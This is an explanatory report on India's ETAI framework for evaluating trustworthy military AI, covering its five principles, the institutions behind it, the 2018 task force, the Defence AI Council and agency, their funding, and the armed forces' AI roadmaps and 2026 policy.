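# India's ETAI Framework for Trustworthy Military AI and Its Place in Defence Policy

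## What ETAI is and who produced it

Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) is a framework, with companion guidelines, for judging whether the artificial intelligence systems of India's armed forces are trustworthy. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024 with Samir V. Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). The CDS is India's most senior military officer, and DRDO is the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Nearly everything publicly known about ETAI's contents comes from the ministry's roughly one-page press release of that day, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its press cuttings.

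According to the release, Chauhan argued that recent conflicts had shown how AI is changing warfare, and that military AI must work as intended and withstand attack by an adversary. Kamat said reliability and robustness were now essential to prevent failed missions and unintended consequences. In the release, neither cites a particular Indian system or an accident as the reason for the framework.

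All the institutions connected with ETAI belong to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry has five departments, and its *Annual Report 2024-25* describes what each one does. The Department of Defence Research and Development is responsible for designing sensors, weapons and other equipment. Its secretary also chairs DRDO, which was founded in 1958 and has 36 laboratories and units. The Department of Defence Production oversees manufacturing, much of it through state-owned companies such as Hindustan Aeronautics and Bharat Electronics. The CDS is secretary of the Department of Military Affairs, which includes the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint staff that works on common doctrine, training and planning for the three services.

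The heads of two departments, Military Affairs and Defence Research, launched ETAI. The press release doesn't mention the defence minister, who chairs the Defence AI Council (DAIC), or anyone from Defence Production, whose secretary chairs the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA). The release may not list everyone who attended, and the omissions matter little, but they do place ETAI on the research side of the ministry.

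### The five principles

The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The release lists them without defining them. The definitions given here are the usual ones in the field, and the examples of military failures are invented rather than taken from ETAI or Indian service.

A reliable system performs equally well each time it does the same job, and a robust one still performs well when conditions change. Suppose an army trains an image classifier to find tanks in daylight footage of a desert, and it does very well in testing. When the army flies it over snow-covered mountains, it misses half the tanks because it had learned to look for dark shapes on sand.

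Safety concerns the harm a system can do with no enemy involved, such as a driverless supply truck running over a soldier it failed to recognise lying on the track. Security concerns what an enemy can do to the system, such as slipping mislabelled pictures into the training data, which may teach a classifier to mistake one type of missile launcher for a lorry. Engineers often call resistance to such attacks "robustness" as well, so these two principles overlap, and the release does not show where ETAI draws the line between them.

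Transparency means that the people who use or examine a system can find out what its output is based on. For example, a naval officer's screen might show only a threat score of 90 out of 100 for an approaching boat. The score may be based on the boat's course and speed, or on an old database entry about another vessel with the same name, and the officer has a minute to decide without knowing which.

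Fairness matters in military AI because soldiers also deal with civilians. If a checkpoint's face-matching system were trained mostly on faces from one part of the country, it could wrongly flag travellers from another part several times as often, and soldiers would then detain more innocent people from there. Privacy is also a concern, since a text model trained on personnel files might reveal a soldier's home address or medical history to anyone who phrased the question cleverly enough.

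The officials did not give the five principles equal weight in their reported remarks. Chauhan spoke of systems that work and resist attack, and Kamat wanted them to be reliable, robust, transparent and safe. Fairness and privacy appear only in the release's list of principles, so the public record contains even less about them than about the other three. The officials may simply have focused on what a general and a weapons scientist would naturally discuss at a launch.

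### Risk-based assessment

Suma Varughese, the DRDO director general whose laboratories cover computing and cyber security, called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework" made specifically for defence. She added that its principles, criteria and measures would apply equally well to other sectors.

A risk-based assessment matches scrutiny to the harm a failure could do. The assessor lists the ways a system can fail and estimates how likely and how severe each failure would be. A common rule of thumb is to rank failures by likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose two systems are each wrong one time in fifty. One forecasts how many truck tyres a depot will need, and its mistakes cause a week's delay. The other marks vehicles as hostile for a missile crew, and its mistakes can kill dozens of people. Because the harm differs so much, the tyre forecaster gets a light check, while the targeting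 aid faces much harder tests, must have a person confirm each target, or is not fielded at all.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide. Nobody has a good estimate of p for a rare disaster, especially in a future war, so many schemes replace the numbers with bands such as low, medium and high and decide in advance which combinations are unacceptable. Someone must then accept the risk that remains after mitigation. Some schemes classify a whole system by its use and others score each hazard within it separately, and Varughese's phrase fits either kind.

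### The framework and the guidelines

ETAI has two parts, a framework and a set of guidelines. The framework contains the five principles and, under them, what the release calls a "comprehensive set of criteria" for evaluating trustworthy AI. The guidelines contain specific measures for meeting those criteria. Developers are to build these measures into the "AI pipeline", the work from collecting data through training and testing to use in the field.

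As a hypothetical example, a criterion under the principle of robustness might be that a drone's classifier must lose no more than a set share of its accuracy in fog. The matching measures would be to add foggy images to the training data and test the classifier separately in fog before delivery. A developer would work from the measures, and an evaluator would check the result against the criterion.

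Varughese spoke of the framework's "principles, criteria and measures", whereas the release puts the measures in the guidelines. She was most likely using "framework" for the whole package. Outsiders can't be sure without the text, and the framework may well include measures of some kind, with the guidelines explaining how to carry them out.

Setting measures along the whole pipeline, and not only at a final inspection, helps developers find faults earlier. The European Defence Agency, the European Union's body for military cooperation, says in its guidance on trustworthy military AI that developers usually train and test models on a few curated datasets, isolated from the larger systems and real surroundings in which the models will have to work. To address this weakness, it proposes a ten-step process with a review and a period of testing at the end of each phase, so that developers can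 find a fault in the data before anyone builds a weapon around it. No public source shows that ETAI borrows from the European scheme, or how many stages ETAI has.

### Why a cryptology laboratory

Chauhan congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group (SAG), a DRDO laboratory in Delhi, on developing the framework. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), another DRDO laboratory in Bengaluru, was the more obvious candidate to develop it but does not appear in the release.

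SAG works mainly on cryptology, information security and cyber security, and DRDO calls it one of the country's premier agencies in those fields. DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)* gives its mission as building mathematical and computing tools for analysing security and IT products, along with facilities for probing electronics and studying communication signals and protocols. In November 2024, weeks after the launch, SAG signed a research agreement with NIT Delhi (2024), an engineering institute. The agreement's preamble similarly describes SAG's work as a source of critical inputs for the analysis of security systems. An undated recruitment notice, DRDO's *Walk-in Interview for Selection of Eleven (11) Junior Research Fellows*, offers ten places at SAG and one at a sister laboratory, all for work in cryptology.

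CAIR opened in October 1986 with a programme in AI, robotics, cognition and control systems. According to DRDO, it absorbed a radar laboratory's groups working on command systems, networking and secret communications in November 2000, and now builds mission-critical products for secure battlefield communication and information management. When the government told Parliament in August 2022 which DRDO laboratories were dedicated to AI, it named CAIR and two newer "young scientist" laboratories, one for AI and one for cognitive technology, but not SAG.

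The release does not say why SAG was chosen, so the explanations here are inference. One plausible reason is that cryptologists routinely examine other people's systems as an attacker would, which is relevant to Chauhan's worry about adversaries. It may also have seemed sensible not to let the laboratory that makes many of the systems set the criteria for evaluating them.

If independence was the aim, SAG meets it only in part. DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)* shows that SAG and CAIR are in the same cluster of laboratories under the same director general, the post Varughese held at the launch. Their subjects also overlap. CAIR works on information security too, and DRDO says its charter includes making AI dependable enough for critical military use.

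CAIR, like SAG, is involved in testing AI. It mentors a project by Chistats, a company in Pune. DRDO's *Development of Tools for Data Assessment, Active Learning & Believability* describes the project as a set of web-based tools for validating and improving defence AI models. One module assesses the data, and another deals with what the project calls "AI believability". The intended users are the service headquarters and DRDO. The description does not state whether the tools apply ETAI's criteria.

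### Guidelines before and after the launch

DRDO had an AI framework before ETAI. On 1 August 2022 Ajay Bhatt, the junior defence minister, told the upper house of Parliament in a written reply that DRDO had an AI "framework and guidelines for projects and programmes" in force. According to the reply, published in the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), all of DRDO's system laboratories had also started AI technology groups to bring AI features into all their products. Bhatt did not give the document's title, date or contents. Going by his wording, it covered DRDO's own work, whereas ETAI's title mentions the armed forces. Officials have not said whether ETAI grew out of the earlier guidelines, replaced them or left them in force.

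In February 2026, Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, spoke to the news agency ANI at the India-AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to ANI's report, published in Lokmat Times as *Cannot afford to depend on AI models coming from abroad* (2026), she said that DRDO had developed "two key frameworks". She described one of them, ETAI, as a way of building resilience into AI-enabled systems. The other gave developers a structured approach and guidelines for validating and verifying AI solutions. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need.

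Those guidelines are most likely the ETAI guidelines, but the report gives no title, so this is uncertain. The 2024 release also promised developers and evaluators "a structured approach", and a reporter could easily have mistaken a framework and its guidelines for two frameworks. No separate DRDO document of that description appears to be public. However, Kaushik could have meant a newer document, because sixteen months had passed since the launch, and validation and verification is a narrower subject than measures for the whole pipeline. Kaushik could even have meant the 2022 guidelines.

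### What is public of the text

As of December 2026, neither the ETAI framework nor the guidelines appear to have been published in full. The published accounts are based on the same release. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, carried it almost word for word, and The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* summarised and quoted it. Scholars have had no fuller source. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, writes that ETAI provides structured criteria for the whole development life cycle of an AI system, and cites IndiaAI's copy of the release for the launch.

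The DRDO and HQ IDS chapters of the ministry's annual report for 2024-25 do not mention ETAI. The DRDO chapter runs to about thirty pages and includes an artificial knee, a hand grenade filled with rubber balls and guidelines on industry groups. The HQ IDS chapter records new joint doctrines for cyberspace and amphibious operations. Annual reports give more space to hardware, so the omission is weak evidence that ETAI mattered little inside the ministry, but it leaves outsiders with no official account of ETAI's first months.

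The public cannot see the details that would show how demanding ETAI is. It is not known whether the framework has risk levels, how many there are, or what would put a targeting aid in a higher one than a tyre forecaster. The tests, the pass marks and the consequences of failing are also unknown. Nor is it clear whether a system must be reassessed after an update, which matters for software that its makers retrain every few months. The release refers to "evaluators" without identifying them. They could be SAG's own staff, the laboratory or company that built the system, officers of the service that will use it, or outsiders, and the release does not say which of them, if any, signs off.

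## The 2018 task force and the council and agency that followed

### The task force and its report

The Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency both originated in a task force that the Department of Defence Production set up in February 2018, more than six years before the launch of ETAI. Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, who heads Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups. According to the founding order, quoted in the defence magazine FORCE, the department set up the task force because experts expected AI to have a "transformative impact" on national security, the same technology could serve economic growth and military superiority, and India had plenty of engineers to work on it.

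The task force had 18 members, according to FORCE. They included Gulshan Rai, then National Cyber Security Coordinator; the head of state-owned Bharat Electronics; and representatives of the three services, the defence ministry, the space agency and the Atomic Energy Commission. GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* gives the total as 17 and also lists the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai. Think tanks were also represented. That July, one member wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) that the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons was a global debate, and that AI's other uses could benefit the Indian military immensely even if the military set such weapons aside for now.

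On 21 March 2018 the junior defence minister, Subhash Bhamre, described the task force's job in a written reply to the lower house of Parliament (Ministry of Defence, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The government had asked it to study how to apply AI to national security and defence, look at what other leading countries and Indian agencies were doing, identify priorities and make recommendations. Bhamre named drones, robotics, decision aids and logistics as possible uses, and listed four research projects, including a multi-agent robotic system and a tool for summarising intelligence reports. He was not asked how the military would check that such systems worked, and he did not mention it.

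The task force gave its final report to the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 June 2018. NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018) quotes a ministry statement that she received it "to accept it and to implement its recommendations". OpenGov Asia, summarising the same statement, reported that the task force had consulted officers of the three services and the Coast Guard, and representatives of all the state-owned defence companies. The task force wanted India to become a significant power in military AI, in fields from aviation to cyber and biological warfare. Because private companies did most of India's AI work, it recommended that the government work with start-ups and industry. It also proposed policies and institutions to "regulate and encourage robust AI-based technologies", the closest the summary comes to ETAI's subject.

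Ajay Bhatt, who later held the same junior post as Bhamre, gave Parliament a list of the main recommendations on 28 March 2022. Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* reprints his reply, which has seven items:

- make AI part of defence strategy
- create the DAIC and the DAIPA
- develop a framework for managing data, with an office and an officer in charge of it
- enlarge the data centres and set up a "centrally facilitated network of Test Beds"
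- create a framework for working with industry and start-ups and for handling intellectual property
- run AI courses in all defence training centres
- earmark Rs 1,000 crore a year for AI from the defence budget for five years (a crore is ten million, so this is ten billion rupees a year)

A test bed is a place with the equipment and data to try out a system before anyone relies on it. A network of test beds would have given the services somewhere to do the kind of evaluation ETAI describes.

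Bhatt's reply gives March 2018 as the task force's starting date, and Business Standard reported that Defence Secretary Ajay Kumar said in a July 2022 speech that it had finished within three months. The ministry's later order refers to a founding order of 2 February, and counted from that date the work took nearly five months. The members may not have begun until March.

### The council

The Ministry of Defence acted on the report seven months later. Its order creating the two bodies, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), is dated 8 February 2019. A deputy secretary in the Department of Defence Production signed it. Joshi (2026), however, writes in *AI in Modern Warfare* that acceptance took "another year".

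The order sets up the DAIC under the defence minister. Its other official members are the chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Defence Secretary, the Secretary for Defence Production, the Secretary of DRDO, the financial adviser for the defence services, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the officer who runs HQ IDS. The Secretary for Defence Production is also the council's member secretary, who would normally prepare its agenda and papers. The council also includes "eminent representatives" of industry and academia, but the order does not specify how many.

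The council must meet twice a year, and more often if needed. Most of its seven duties concern getting AI into use: making AI part of defence strategy, giving strategic direction, guiding data sharing, guiding partnerships with industry, and reviewing recommendations on acquiring technology and on start-ups. The other two are to set policies to deter "social and technology misuse" and to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI in defence, which is the duty closest to ETAI.

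The order does not define any of those adjectives or explain what a review consists of. The council could read a short paper from each service once a year, or it could examine a particular targeting system and question the people who built it. The order gives the council no express power to stop a project, but it would hardly need one, since the minister chairs it and the service chiefs sit on it. The same clause describes the council's focus as "high quality and speedy adoption of AI-enabled systems at scale", so the members who review safety are also supposed to speed up adoption.

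The order also requires every organisation in the ministry to build AI into its strategy "in an appropriate manner", which leaves much to each organisation's discretion. Training centres must identify the AI courses they need and offer them. The service headquarters are to sponsor suitable people for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates, and the order encourages staff to take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies.

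### The agency

The DAIPA is the working body under the council. Under the order, the Secretary for Defence Production chairs the agency and also handles the council's business. The department's additional secretary is the agency's member secretary. The service headquarters send three representatives. HQ IDS, DRDO and the state-owned defence companies also send representatives, and industry and academia again have seats.

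The agency has ten duties. It must "evolve and adopt standards" for developing technology and delivering AI projects, tailor standard operating procedures for the same work, and choose a preferred technology stack, the common software and hardware on which defence developers would build. It also reviews how the ministry sorts and ranks proposed uses of AI, including the release of money as projects reach their milestones. It must ensure that projects are delivered on time, on budget and at high quality, and then review plans to extend them to more users. The remaining duties cover intellectual property, contracts with industry partners, the supply of skilled staff and incentives to add AI to existing systems.

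### Who would test the systems

The order does not give any organisation the job of testing AI systems or certifying them as fit for use. The DAIPA reviews "high quality delivery", but a committee can do that from progress reports. Suppose a contractor delivers a drone's target classifier on schedule and reports that it is 95 per cent accurate. To know whether that figure is reliable, the agency would need an independent tester to run the classifier on images the contractor had never seen, perhaps with smoke or camouflage in them.

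The order mentions two existing inspection bodies, the Directorate General of Quality Assurance and its aeronautical counterpart, but only in the list of organisations that must build AI into their strategies. It gives them no new inspection duties. They may have checked AI products under their ordinary powers over military equipment, and the order does not prevent this.

The proposed network of test beds does not appear in the order either. The DAIPA can spend its money on "AI related infrastructure", which could cover test beds, so the ministry may have meant to leave the choice to the agency. Bhatt's 2022 reply, as reprinted by Indian Defence Industries, reports nothing about test beds, though it describes progress on several other recommendations. For instance, the services had written a data policy, appointed data management officers and sent officers on AI courses.

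### The money

The order provides two streams of funding for five years. Each service headquarters must set aside Rs 100 crore a year from its own budget to develop AI applications, and the ministry allocates another Rs 100 crore a year to the DAIPA. The agency's share is for projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training. If the three services and the agency all received the full amount, the total would be Rs 400 crore a year, or Rs 2,000 crore over five years.

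| | Each year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| DAIPA | Rs 100 crore | Rs 500 crore |
| Army, Navy and Air Force together | Rs 300 crore | Rs 1,500 crore |
| Total under the order | Rs 400 crore | Rs 2,000 crore |
| Task force's recommendation | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 5,000 crore |

The ministry thus ordered at most 40 per cent of the funding its task force had wanted, and three-quarters of that was to come from the services' existing budgets. According to figures in the Standing Committee on Defence's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the defence services' budget for 2021-22 was about Rs 347,000 crore, so Rs 400 crore was a little over 0.1 per cent of it. The Army's Rs 100 crore was about 0.05 per cent of its allocation.

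These are planned sums. The order lets the DAIC review and adjust the funding requirement, so the actual amounts may have been higher or lower. Firstpost's *How is India ramping up use of AI in the military* reports an annual DAIPA budget of $12 million, which is the same Rs 100 crore at about 83 rupees to the dollar, but this is also an allocation. No public figure has surfaced for what the agency or the services spent, although the ministry's annual reports and detailed budget papers for those years might contain one.

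It is also unclear whether the funding continued. India's financial year begins in April, so the five years were probably 2019-20 to 2023-24, and the last of them ended about six months before the ETAI launch. Later records of funding and plans for military AI concern other bodies. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that DRDO had allocated Rs 24 crore for AI to its centres of excellence. In February 2026 an Army representative told the Standing Committee on Defence that the Army was leading work on a high-powered AI computing cloud for all three services. Neither statement shows whether the DAIPA still had its own budget. A newer policy paper from HQ IDS is unlikely to help, since Bose, reviewing it in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, found that it gave little detail on budgets, timelines and governance structures.

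### How often the council has met

At two meetings a year, the DAIC should have met about fifteen times by December 2026. No date, agenda or decision from any meeting has surfaced publicly. This is weak evidence that the council is inactive, because a body made up of the defence minister and the service chiefs might well keep its business confidential.

There is also little evidence that the council has been active. According to Business Standard, Ajay Kumar said in July 2022 that the task force's recommendations "were implemented through the Defence AI Council". He should have known, since he had a seat on the council as Defence Secretary. But he was giving a welcome speech at a product exhibition, and the report of it mentions no particular decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, Mohan, a retired air vice marshal, describes the council and the agency as operational since 2019,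 citing the ministry's March 2022 statement to Parliament. That statement confirms that the ministry created both bodies and gives their purpose, but does not mention a meeting of either.

### Whether either body commissioned ETAI

ETAI would be useful to the DAIC because a minister and a group of service chiefs cannot inspect a neural network themselves. To review whether the services use AI safely, they need common criteria and a report from someone who has applied them. ETAI only partly matches the council's duty, however. The terms "safe", "secure" and "privacy assured" in that duty have counterparts among ETAI's principles, and "ethical" overlaps with fairness, but the duty does not mention reliability or transparency. The duty also concerns how AI is used, whereas ETAI is for evaluating systems. A unit could take a face-matching system that meets every technical criterion and use it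 to follow people it has no authority to watch.

ETAI overlaps more closely with the work assigned to the DAIPA. The agency was to adopt standards for developing and delivering AI projects, and the ETAI guidelines contain measures for developers to build in from data collection onwards. Some of the agency's standards might have dealt only with project management, such as what documents a contractor hands over at each milestone. Still, a reader of the order in 2019 would have expected a document like ETAI to come from the DAIPA or at least to carry its name. The Department of Defence Production, which runs the agency, also already had a standards office. Gowri notes that the armed forces standardise their requirements through the department's Directorate of Standardisation, which also adopts civilian Indian standards.

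DRDO and the CDS launched ETAI instead. Both had a connection to the council. Kamat had a DAIC seat as head of DRDO. General Chauhan, the CDS, did not have one, at least under the original order, because the government created his post only at the end of 2019. The ministry may have added the CDS since. Even if it did not, he is connected to the council through the head of HQ IDS, who is a member and now comes under the CDS.

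No public record shows that the council or the agency asked for ETAI or approved it, and a connection of this kind does not show that the council did. The launch release mentions neither body. Gowri, Joshi and Mohan each describe the council, the agency and ETAI within a few lines of one another without linking ETAI to either body.

India's statements abroad do not establish the link either. In 2025 the Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, a paper on military AI for the UN Secretary-General, listed ETAI's five principles and offered them as a foundation for further discussions on regulation. It also described India as still "developing" the framework, months after the launch. By October 2026 the wording had changed. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) quotes Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of Parliament, telling the UN General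 Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed" such a framework. DRDO may have kept revising the text after the launch, or a diplomat may have worded the submission loosely. Neither the submission nor the remarks quoted by IANS name the body responsible for the framework.

It seems somewhat more likely that DRDO wrote ETAI on its own initiative, with the CDS's support, than that the DAIC requested it at an unpublicised meeting. DRDO already had AI guidelines for its own projects by August 2022, and the Press Information Bureau release that mentions them describes the council and the agency just beforehand without connecting either to the guidelines. If the defence minister's own council had ordered ETAI, the ministry's press office would probably have given the minister some of the credit.

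## The 2022 product list and the armed forces' AI plans

### The 2020 primer

The armed forces asked for something like ETAI almost five years before DRDO launched it. In January 2020, the doctrine directorate of Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff wrote the *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces*, a booklet of about fifty pages that explained the technology to the services at all levels. The primer called for "comprehensive trials, testing and certification" before any AI application entered service, and added that someone still had to draw up the standards, policies and protocols for this. Among the challenges, it listed India's lack of a code of conduct, legislation, certification or legal framework for military AI, and civilian standards of safety and performance that often did not carry over to military use.

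The primer also shows why such testing is hard. As the staff define the terms, an automated system always gives the same output for the same input, while an autonomous one reasons from probabilities and may behave differently each time. A single successful trial of an autonomous system therefore proves little. To be 95 per cent sure that a robot sentry fails in fewer than one run in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure, because a sentry that failed one time in a hundred would still get through 300 runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). The result would hold only for the conditions of the trial.

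Several of ETAI's later themes are already in the booklet. The staff worried about biased training data, enemies tampering with data, and trapdoors in open-source software. They suggested audits to check whether an algorithm worked as its makers intended and treated similar cases alike, which is close to a test of fairness.

They also proposed that the services start with uses that harm nobody directly, such as predicting breakdowns, reading surveillance images and managing supplies. After user trials and checks by inspection agencies, the services would deploy these systems widely and move on to offensive cyber operations, surveillance swarms and robot sentries. On lethal AI weapons, the staff advised "due cognisance" of international norms but did not want India to fall behind its adversaries.

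In the same booklet, the staff feared that AI products would be obsolete before they reached the troops, and wanted a fast-track purchasing route. They blamed developers for promising too much and the services for demanding too much, and suggested buying systems in successive versions, or "blocks". This is sensible for software, but each new version of a trained model can fail in new ways, so buying in blocks requires more of the testing that the staff also wanted.

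The foreword promised a joint doctrine on AI once there was enough momentum. A year later, *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (Bommakanti, 2021) found that existing service and joint doctrines had a limited view of AI or none, although all three services already used it in some form. By March 2022 the services had an AI sub-committee and a joint working group, according to the parliamentary reply reprinted by Indian Defence Industries. The reply does not mention testing standards. ETAI is the obvious candidate for the standards the primer said were missing. However, it came from a DRDO laboratory, and there is no public evidence that the laboratory was responding to the joint staff's request.

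### The 75 products and the project counts

In July 2022 the Ministry of Defence held a symposium and exhibition called "AI in Defence", where it presented 75 AI products. In a May 2026 overview for CLAWS, a New Delhi think tank on land warfare, Amita Pilania names four kinds of exhibit: command and surveillance systems, unmanned robotic systems, intrusion detectors and voice analysis. She gives no test results or stage of development for any of them.

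A list of products without test results gives little evidence of whether they are useful. For example, a hypothetical intrusion detector for a border fence might spot 95 per cent of intruders and raise a false alarm for only 2 per cent of harmless movements. If a thousand animals and villagers pass on a night when one intruder does, the guards get about twenty false alarms and, most likely, one real one. They may soon start ignoring the alarms. A buyer would need to know the rates of both missed intruders and false alarms, measured at a fence like the one where the detector will be used.

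It is also unclear who made the 75 products. CLAWS credits "over 75" to two DRDO laboratories, CAIR and the young scientists' laboratory for AI. *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026), a brief for the joint-warfare think tank CENJOWS, instead treats "over 75" products as part of the DAIPA's job, to be delivered through the state-owned defence companies (DPSUs) and the services. Neither source gives a breakdown.

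The government's replies to Parliament concern a different list, the projects in each DPSU's own AI roadmap. Together the roadmaps contained 61 projects on 28 March 2022, and the companies had completed 26 of them. By 1 August, according to the Press Information Bureau, they had completed 40 of 70.

If each project produced one product, the August figure means the DPSUs supplied at most 40 finished products to the exhibition of 75 held weeks earlier. At least 35 exhibits were therefore either unfinished or came from elsewhere, such as DRDO, the services or start-ups. The two lists probably overlap, so adding them together could count some products twice, and it would be a mistake to treat one as an update of the other. Shaw's figure of "over 75" in 2026 repeats the number from 2022, so it is not a sign of progress.

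Neither reply defines "completed". It could mean that a company had built a prototype, delivered a product or seen a regiment use it for a year. Later remarks by Samir Kumar Sinha, the ministry's Director-General for Acquisition, suggest reading the word cautiously. He told a seminar in January 2025 that Indian defence manufacturers, public and private, were still in the early stages of putting AI into military platforms, according to WebJosh's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*. His remarks and the replies can both be true if most of the 40 projects were stand-alone software or factory tools, since a program that transcribes speech is much easier to finish than a missile that recognises its target.

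### The Army's roadmap

The services have their own plans for using AI, separate from the DPSU roadmaps for what companies will make. The Army's plan is the best known, though its text does not appear to be public. Vajiram and Ravi's *Indian Army’s AI Roadmap*, a coaching company's summary of an Indian Express report, says the Army wants to bring AI, machine learning and the analysis of very large datasets into its operations by 2026-27. If that means the financial year, the deadline is the end of March 2027.

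The Army sped up its AI plans after Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir in May 2025. Its first priority is software that merges feeds from drones, satellites, aircraft and ground sensors to give a better picture of the battlefield. It also wants text summarisers and chatbots based on large language models, facial recognition, war-gaming tools, predictive maintenance and navigation without GPS.

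The Directorate General of Information Systems is responsible for much of this. It is setting up a laboratory to develop models and a task force with members from other Army directorates. The task force's duties include training, data sharing, maintenance, research and bringing AI into procurement. The summary does not list independent evaluation among them.

The Army also intends to write AI features into its General Staff Qualitative Requirements, the technical benchmarks for new equipment. The reported plan is to require that equipment such as radios include AI. ETAI's criteria would be useful to the Army if it also required that the AI still work under conditions such as enemy jamming.

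Some systems are already in use. CLAWS quotes Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, head of the Army's electronics and mechanical engineers, as saying that the Army used AI "extensively" during Operation Sindoor to combine data from many sensors and sources in real time. He said it used 23 applications in all. One sorted electronic intelligence to identify and rank threats. Others forecast the weather, and a system called Trinetra, linked to the Army's Project Sanjay, gave commanders a single operational picture.

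This is better evidence than an exhibition, because soldiers relied on the software in a conflict. But Sahni was describing how much the Army used it, and the overview does not report how often it was right. The operation took place seven months after the ETAI launch, but the overview does not discuss whether anyone had assessed any of the 23 applications against ETAI's criteria.

In January 2026 the Army launched a platform that tracks supplies from individual units up to headquarters. On 17 February it showed a set of home-built systems with both military and civilian uses at the AI summit in New Delhi, according to *Indian Army puts up a show with homegrown dual-use AI systems* (2026). The next day it held a seminar there on "smartising the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. However, The CSR Journal's *Indian Army Explores AI To “Smartise Kill Chain” At AI Impact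 Summit* (2026) describes plans that were mostly for engineering support, predictive maintenance and logistics.

### The Navy and the Air Force

Shaw writes that the Army, Navy and Air Force all have comprehensive AI roadmaps, but describes only the Army's in any detail. No text of the Navy's or the Air Force's roadmap has surfaced.

The Excelsior's *AI in defence* (2026) lists the Navy's Maritime Information Management and Analysis Centre among the AI projects that the forces have already put into operation. The Navy also uses AI to predict when engines will need repair, and is developing autonomous vessels to hunt submarines. In an April paper, Vikramaditya (2026), a naval captain, argues that the main problem is the lack of a network, data standards and institutions that would let isolated capabilities work together. The paper recommends small, immediately useful deployments while the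 Navy builds these foundations.

The Air Force has a Unit for Digitisation, Automation, AI and App Networking, or UDAAN (Hindi for "flight"). According to the Press Information Bureau, the unit was developing many applications in August 2022, including some for a campaign planning and analysis system. The government did not say at the time which applications squadrons were using.

Gowri sees the same problem as Vikramaditya across the whole defence establishment, where each organisation builds its AI "in silos". This affects evaluation as well as efficiency. Shaw gives the example of a logistics planner that leaves out Air Force transport because nobody merged the datasets. Such a planner could do very well when tested on Army data alone, and a commander would have no reason to suspect that it omitted half the available aircraft.

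One long-range plan, the *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap 2025*, is on the ministry's website. HQ IDS wrote it with DRDO, industry and academia. Gowri describes it as a blueprint for modernisation over the next fifteen years that includes uses for AI. It covers all three services and all kinds of equipment, so it isn't a substitute for the separate AI roadmaps.

### The tri-service policy of March 2026

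HQ IDS released two documents on consecutive days in March 2026. The defence minister launched *Defence Forces Vision 2047* on 10 March. The ministry's announcement, reprinted in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), describes a general plan for integrating the three services, with short-, medium- and long-term goals. The announcement mentions "advanced technologies" but not AI.

The AI policy followed on 11 March at a seminar in New Delhi about India's neighbours. Aviation Defence Universe's *National Seminar* (2026) calls it a "landmark policy document" on military AI that promotes "responsible innovation". At the same event, CAIR launched SAMADH, a platform that gives commanders real-time awareness of drones, including swarms. The article does not describe any evaluation of SAMADH.

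The policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders depend on secondhand accounts, two of which differ in emphasis. Pubby (2026) reports in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* that the policy "formally embraces" lethal autonomous weapons, alongside drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis, while retaining "meaningful human oversight". Bose gives more weight to the policy's treatment of responsible and trustworthy AI, including accountability, transparency and compliance with international humanitarian norms, but wanted a deeper discussion of who is accountable for autonomous weapons and how they might escalate a conflict.

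Pubby's word "embraces" could mean anything from paying for research to a firm intention to buy. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. If HQ IDS now counts them among its key capabilities, it has moved some way from the primer, which gave priority to non-lethal uses. The move is still consistent with India's diplomacy, which Pradhan describes as favouring flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability and the laws of war.

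"Meaningful human oversight" could describe two arrangements. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it. The two are very different when a missile is thirty seconds away. Gowri expects militaries to move from the first to the second as their systems improve, and eventually to full automation. At the February summit, Lieutenant General Shinghal said the forces still had to work out which decisions commanders could delegate to algorithms, though he insisted that human judgment and command authority remained paramount (Business Standard, 2026).

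Shaw doubts that human supervision is much of a safeguard. People tend to trust a machine's answer over other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified them as missiles, and the crews did not override it in time. Shaw adds that in India, thin air in the high Himalayas impairs the judgment an operator needs to question the system's output, and an officer who wrongly overrules the machine may get more of the blame than one who followed it.

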